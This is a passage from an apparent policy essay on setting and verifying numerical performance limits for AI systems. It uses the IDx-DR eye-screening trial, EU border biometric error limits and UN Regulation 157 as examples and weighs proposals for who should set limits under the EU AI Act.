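An auditor's access matters separately from its independence, as the 85% in the recruitment example shows. Suppose that 100 of the 200 suitable applicants in the provider's test had also been in the training data. The system found 98 of those 100, but only 72 of the other 100. An auditor who reads only the test report sees 170 out of 200, or 85%, and has no reason to doubt it. One who can also submit new applications would measure about 72%, but could not tell whether the provider's test was faulty or the new applicants were harder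 to judge. An auditor with access to the data sets can find the overlap and determine that the test was faulty. A notified body could demand those data, but recruitment software does not need to be assessed by one, so before the sale only the provider can find the mistake.

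## Rules that set numerical limits, and who should set the rest

Regulators have set numerical limits for a few narrow uses of AI and arranged for someone other than the provider to check that they are met. Examples from eye care, border control and motorway driving show what made it possible to agree on a number and how well the numbers have lasted.

### An eye-disease detector in the United States

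Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. IDx-DR, software from the US company IDx, checks photographs of the eye for the condition and gives a result without a doctor's review. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised the software in April 2018 after a trial with 900 patients. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

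The trial took place in ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye trained for four hours and then took the pictures for the software. Certified photographers took a second, more detailed set. Three readers at an independent centre graded that set on an established severity scale without seeing the software's output. A separate company locked the software before the trial and did not let IDx see the results until the end.

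The plan set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For the trial to succeed, the results also had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each at 97.5% confidence. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the other 621 (90% specificity).

The trial established with confidence that the software's true sensitivity was at least 75%. The software met the 85% figure only in the observed result, so 85% is not a guaranteed minimum. Finding 161 of the 198 patients was enough to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, but the software would have had to find about 179 to show, at the same confidence, that its true sensitivity was above 85%.

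The researchers also checked how much missing data could have changed the result, which few of New York's bias auditors did. If the software had been wrong about all 40 participants who had no usable grade from the reading centre, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above 75%. Testing in real clinics mattered even more, because an almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set.

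The trial's designers chose the figures with input from the FDA, and IDx paid for the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the figures reflected both regulatory requirements and "anticipated enrollment numbers". Agreement on the figures was possible because eye specialists already had a severity scale, an experienced reading centre and guidelines on who needs a referral. They also knew that early treatment works and that a false alarm leads only to an examination by a specialist.

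A rule that the software must match a specialist would have been a poor substitute for a numerical limit, because it would have left the required detection rate unclear. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same scale.

The 85% figure does not appear in any law. The FDA's rule for this type of software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires companies to report sensitivity, specificity and two predictive values with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum. It also requires a protocol that defines the level of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a change of that size requires a new submission before sale.

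The FDA later cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in August 2020 and a new version of the original, *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of a third company's product, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients. Those trials also measured how well the product detected more-than-mild disease in people without an earlier diagnosis. Clinics can therefore compare the products on the same measure, although the companies tested them on different patients.

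### Error limits at the EU's borders

The EU's Entry/Exit System records when travellers from outside the EU arrive for short stays and when they leave. It began operating in stages in October 2025 and identifies people by their fingerprints and faces. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets limits on the system's errors.

A stricter cut-off produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so the Commission fixed the rate of false matches and set a maximum for missed matches when a system operates at that rate.

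| Task | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an identity by fingerprint | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Confirm an identity by face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Search the database by fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
| Search the database by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1% |

The decision also specifies how to measure these rates. To count false matches in a search, the system leaves out the traveller's own record and searches all the others, so any match must be wrong. To count missed matches, it includes the traveller's record and checks whether the search finds it. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, must take these measurements at least monthly, on a representative sample of real travellers.

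The decision still sets no confidence level, no consequence for exceeding a limit, and no separate limits for different groups of people. If face matching failed for 10% of travellers in a group that made up 5% of the total, and for 0.5% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.975%, just within the limit. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, points to travellers' right to seek correction or redress, but individual complaints may not reveal such a pattern. The system also deletes the biometric templates after each measurement, which protects travellers but prevents an auditor from repeating the calculation.

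The law that created the Entry/Exit System empowered the Commission to set these values, and the Commission did so in line with the opinion of a committee of member states' representatives. Agreement was easier because the system is central and has one operator, and because a match is either right or wrong. The Commission still refers to "assumed" genuine comparisons, since an impostor may have slipped through. The limits were more than six years old when the system started, and face recognition had improved considerably by then, so they may now be easy to meet.

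### Cars that keep their lane

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. It has been in force since January 2021, and 57 parties have joined it, according to the United Nations. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets many numerical limits. At 60 km/h, for example, a car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

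One rule applies when a slower vehicle cuts in. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/12 metres to lose that difference, and at the original closing speed it would cover this distance in v/12 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow time for the system to react and the brakes to take effect. For a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A tester can recreate this situation on a track and see whether the cars collide.

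The regulation cannot list every situation, so in situations it doesn't cover, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers declare some limits themselves, such as a top speed based on how far ahead the sensors can detect a vehicle. But the regulation caps that speed at 130 km/h, and an outside test organisation examines the manufacturer's evidence.

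Governments reached agreement by limiting the first version to speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The working group also limited it to passenger cars to finish on time, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In September 2020, four months before the regulation entered into force, an expert from Germany proposed raising the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the higher limit in June 2022. Above 60 km/h, the regulation relies on each country's traffic rules for the following distance, so one of its clearest limits is no longer uniform.

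On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulations, track tests and real-world tests among the required evidence, along with monitoring after sale. A co-chair of the working group said the drafts relied more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

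The amount of driving needed to verify a numerical limit helps explain the change. Suppose the limit were one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that its system met the limit, a manufacturer would need about three divided by that rate, or 300 million kilometres, without a fatal crash. It might have to start again after a major software update. A safety case can combine weaker kinds of evidence, but the assessor then has to judge an argument instead of reading a test result. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

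### How the rules score on the seven elements

| Element | IDx-DR | Entry/Exit System | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.0, locked, with one camera model | The central matching system, with no version named | An approved vehicle type, with an identifier for its software |
| Conditions | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis, in primary care | Real travellers at selected border crossings | Certain motorways, up to 130 km/h |
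| Quantity | Sensitivity and specificity | Rates of false and missed matches | Collisions, distances and times in defined situations |
| Method | Comparison with the reading centre's grades | Searches with a known correct answer | Track tests, road tests and a review of the manufacturer's evidence |
| Criterion | Two figures for each measure, one with a confidence level | Maximum rates, without a confidence level | Numbers for some situations, a careful driver for the rest |
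| Evidence | Images and results held by a separate company | Results only | Test documents, and a recorder in the car |
| New check | A protocol for software changes | At least monthly | Rules on modifying an approved type |

IDx-DR comes closest to a complete checkable property, though its numbers applied to only one product. The Entry/Exit System has the best arrangement for repeated checks but provides the weakest evidence to outsiders. Regulation 157 sets precise limits where they can be derived from physics and leaves other requirements open.

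All three cover a narrow use in which people agree on what counts as an error. The screening system also has a narrow use, but there is no agreed record of who is qualified. A panel of recruiters could vote on each application, as the three readers did for each eye. That would make the test repeatable, but employers have no way to check the verdicts on people they reject, whereas doctors can check theirs by following how the disease develops.

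### Fixed limits and open ones

A fixed limit lets an authority compare products and act without first arguing about what is appropriate. If EU law allowed the screening system to reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, the tester's result of 15% would be too high. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude, the variety of high-risk uses is a reason not to set one limit for all of them, but the border and motorway rules show that regulators can set a limit for a single use.

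A more serious problem is that numerical limits go out of date. Germany considered the speed limit in Regulation 157 out of date before it even applied. Manufacturers complain when a limit has become too strict, but nobody in the industry has much reason to complain when one has become too lax. A review date helps in both cases, as does a relative limit, such as half the error rate of screening by hand.

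Companies may also optimise for the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. AI providers can gain a similar advantage without cheating, by testing many versions of a system. A system exactly at the limit passes a test at 95% confidence about one time in twenty. If a provider submits 20 such versions, each tested on new applicants, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A rule with a fixed limit therefore has to count failed attempts and use fresh cases, as the monthly border measurements do.

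#### New Zealand's leaking buildings

Open rules have failed badly too. New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 introduced a code that described results rather than construction methods. Outer walls, for example, had to offer "adequate resistance" to moisture. Builders put up houses with new kinds of cladding over untreated timber, water got in, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

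In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, Peter May (2003) attributes much of the failure to weak accountability. The local councils or private certifiers who approved the plans and inspected the work accepted designs without good evidence that the designs would keep water out.

The code did set some numerical limits, such as a requirement that the frame of a house generally last at least 50 years. But an inspector cannot observe 50 years of durability in a new house, so the limit was of little use without a reliable way to predict it. The code's open wording was one cause of the problem, and a national standard that had allowed untreated timber was another. When Parliament reformed the system in 2004, it kept the result-based code but introduced licences for builders and stricter accreditation for the bodies that approve their work.

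The New Zealand case therefore supports better checks more than fixed limits. It is still a warning for the AI Act, because the maker of a screening system assesses its own product before sale, while a New Zealand house at least had an inspector from outside the building firm.

### Proposals for setting the missing limits

#### Sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai would have general standards define the test methods and leave the limits to specialised standards, called profiles. A profile for clinical software might require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at a stated disease prevalence, and reliable confidence estimates in each demographic group. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

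A recruitment profile could define how to assemble a panel, how many applicants to test and how many qualified people the system may reject. But the same standards committees would probably write it. They are already late with the general standards, and they have tended to avoid value judgements such as how many of these rejections are acceptable. Where nobody yet knows a suitable limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, in which the provider starts with few users and expands only if monitoring finds no sign of harm. An employer using the screening system might begin with one department and have recruiters read every rejected application.

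#### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write technical specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The accuracy standard has missed its deadline, but it is debatable whether citation in 2028 would fall within a "reasonable" period.

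Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft. The Commission set the error limits for the Entry/Exit System in much the same way, so this procedure can produce numerical limits. A provider that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow the common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

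That duty to justify would make a number in a common specification a default rather than an absolute limit. If the default were a 5% rate of wrongful rejections, a company whose system had a 15% rate would have to explain why it protected applicants equally well. The fact that employers have more good applicants than vacancies would hardly justify the higher rate. A company with an unusual but sound product could still sell it. However, the Commission must repeal the specification when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, so a later standard without a number could remove the default.

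#### Licensed private verifiers

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark (2026) call on governments to require AI developers to have private regulators check their compliance. Private firms can hire specialists more easily than most authorities can. The government would license these regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that were careless.

Verifiers also need to know what to verify. If each could set its own limit for recruitment software, providers could choose a lenient verifier, as they can with notified bodies. A government can reduce this problem by setting the limit itself, or by retesting a sample of approved products and publishing each verifier's mistakes. New Zealand's private certifiers also needed official approval, so licensing verifiers without such supervision offers little protection.

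#### Machine-readable permission to deploy

Saparning proposes a signed digital certificate that permits one AI system to operate for one purpose in one jurisdiction. The system gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. By default, every score must reach a threshold for high-risk uses. If the threshold were 70, a system with scores of 90, 85, 88, 60 and 95 would fail because of its 60 for human control, even though its average is 83.6. For uses that affect human safety, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold.

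The certificate refers to a fixed record of the evidence, has an expiry date, and can become invalid after an incident. An employer's software could check the certificate automatically and block any version without permission. This would be a clear improvement for three of the seven elements: the version, the evidence and the trigger for a new check.

Saparning's scores are less convincing. It defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires the score to be high, which makes sense only if the scale is reversed. More importantly, the policy for each jurisdiction and sector sets the threshold, and somebody still has to write that policy. An applicant would also find it harder to dispute a score of 70 for "alignment" than a 15% rate of wrongful rejection.

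#### Declared limits that outsiders can challenge

Rules could let providers keep setting their own limits but require them to publish each limit with the data and reasoning behind it, so that competitors, equality bodies and applicants could object. This approach builds on the objective risk criteria in draft prEN 18228 and on the robustness limits that Paul and Nandy derived from declared values. It would be quick to introduce because nobody would have to agree on a number first.

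The motorway rules suggest that declared limits work best with a cap and an outside examiner. Publication alone is weaker, because a rejected applicant might see that a company permits 20% wrongful rejections but could not make it choose 5%. Liability would give the company a stronger reason to be strict. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR, rather than the doctors who use it, assumes contractual liability, though the paper calls this arrangement exceptional.

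### Who has the authority to choose?

Davis and Schmidt report the objection that private standards bodies have no mandate from voters to make decisions about bias. The same objection applies to any decision about how much harm the public must accept. Voters cannot remove members of a standards committee, and companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings more easily than applicants' groups can.

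Defenders can reply that elected legislators wrote the requirements and chose this procedure, that standards remain voluntary, and that the Commission reviews each one before citing it. Davis and Schmidt concede that criticising the arrangement is easier than finding an alternative within the Act's framework. Removing the committee would not give the decision to voters, because the software company sets the limit when no public body does, and the company has even less of a mandate than the committee.

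This reply justifies letting committees write standards, but not letting them set the limit. The Commission reviews whether a standard fulfils the law, but if the law requires only an "appropriate" level, that review cannot determine whether 5% or 15% is acceptable. The division of work in the border system seems better. Its technical measures came largely from existing standards, while the Commission set the permitted error rates under a power that legislators had given it, with the member states' representatives involved.

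For recruitment, the standards committee could define wrongful rejection, the panel of recruiters and the sample size. The Commission could then propose a default limit in a common specification, publish its reasons and set a date for review. Employers would probably call a limit of 5% too strict and applicants' groups might call it too lax, but both would be arguing with a public authority about a published figure.
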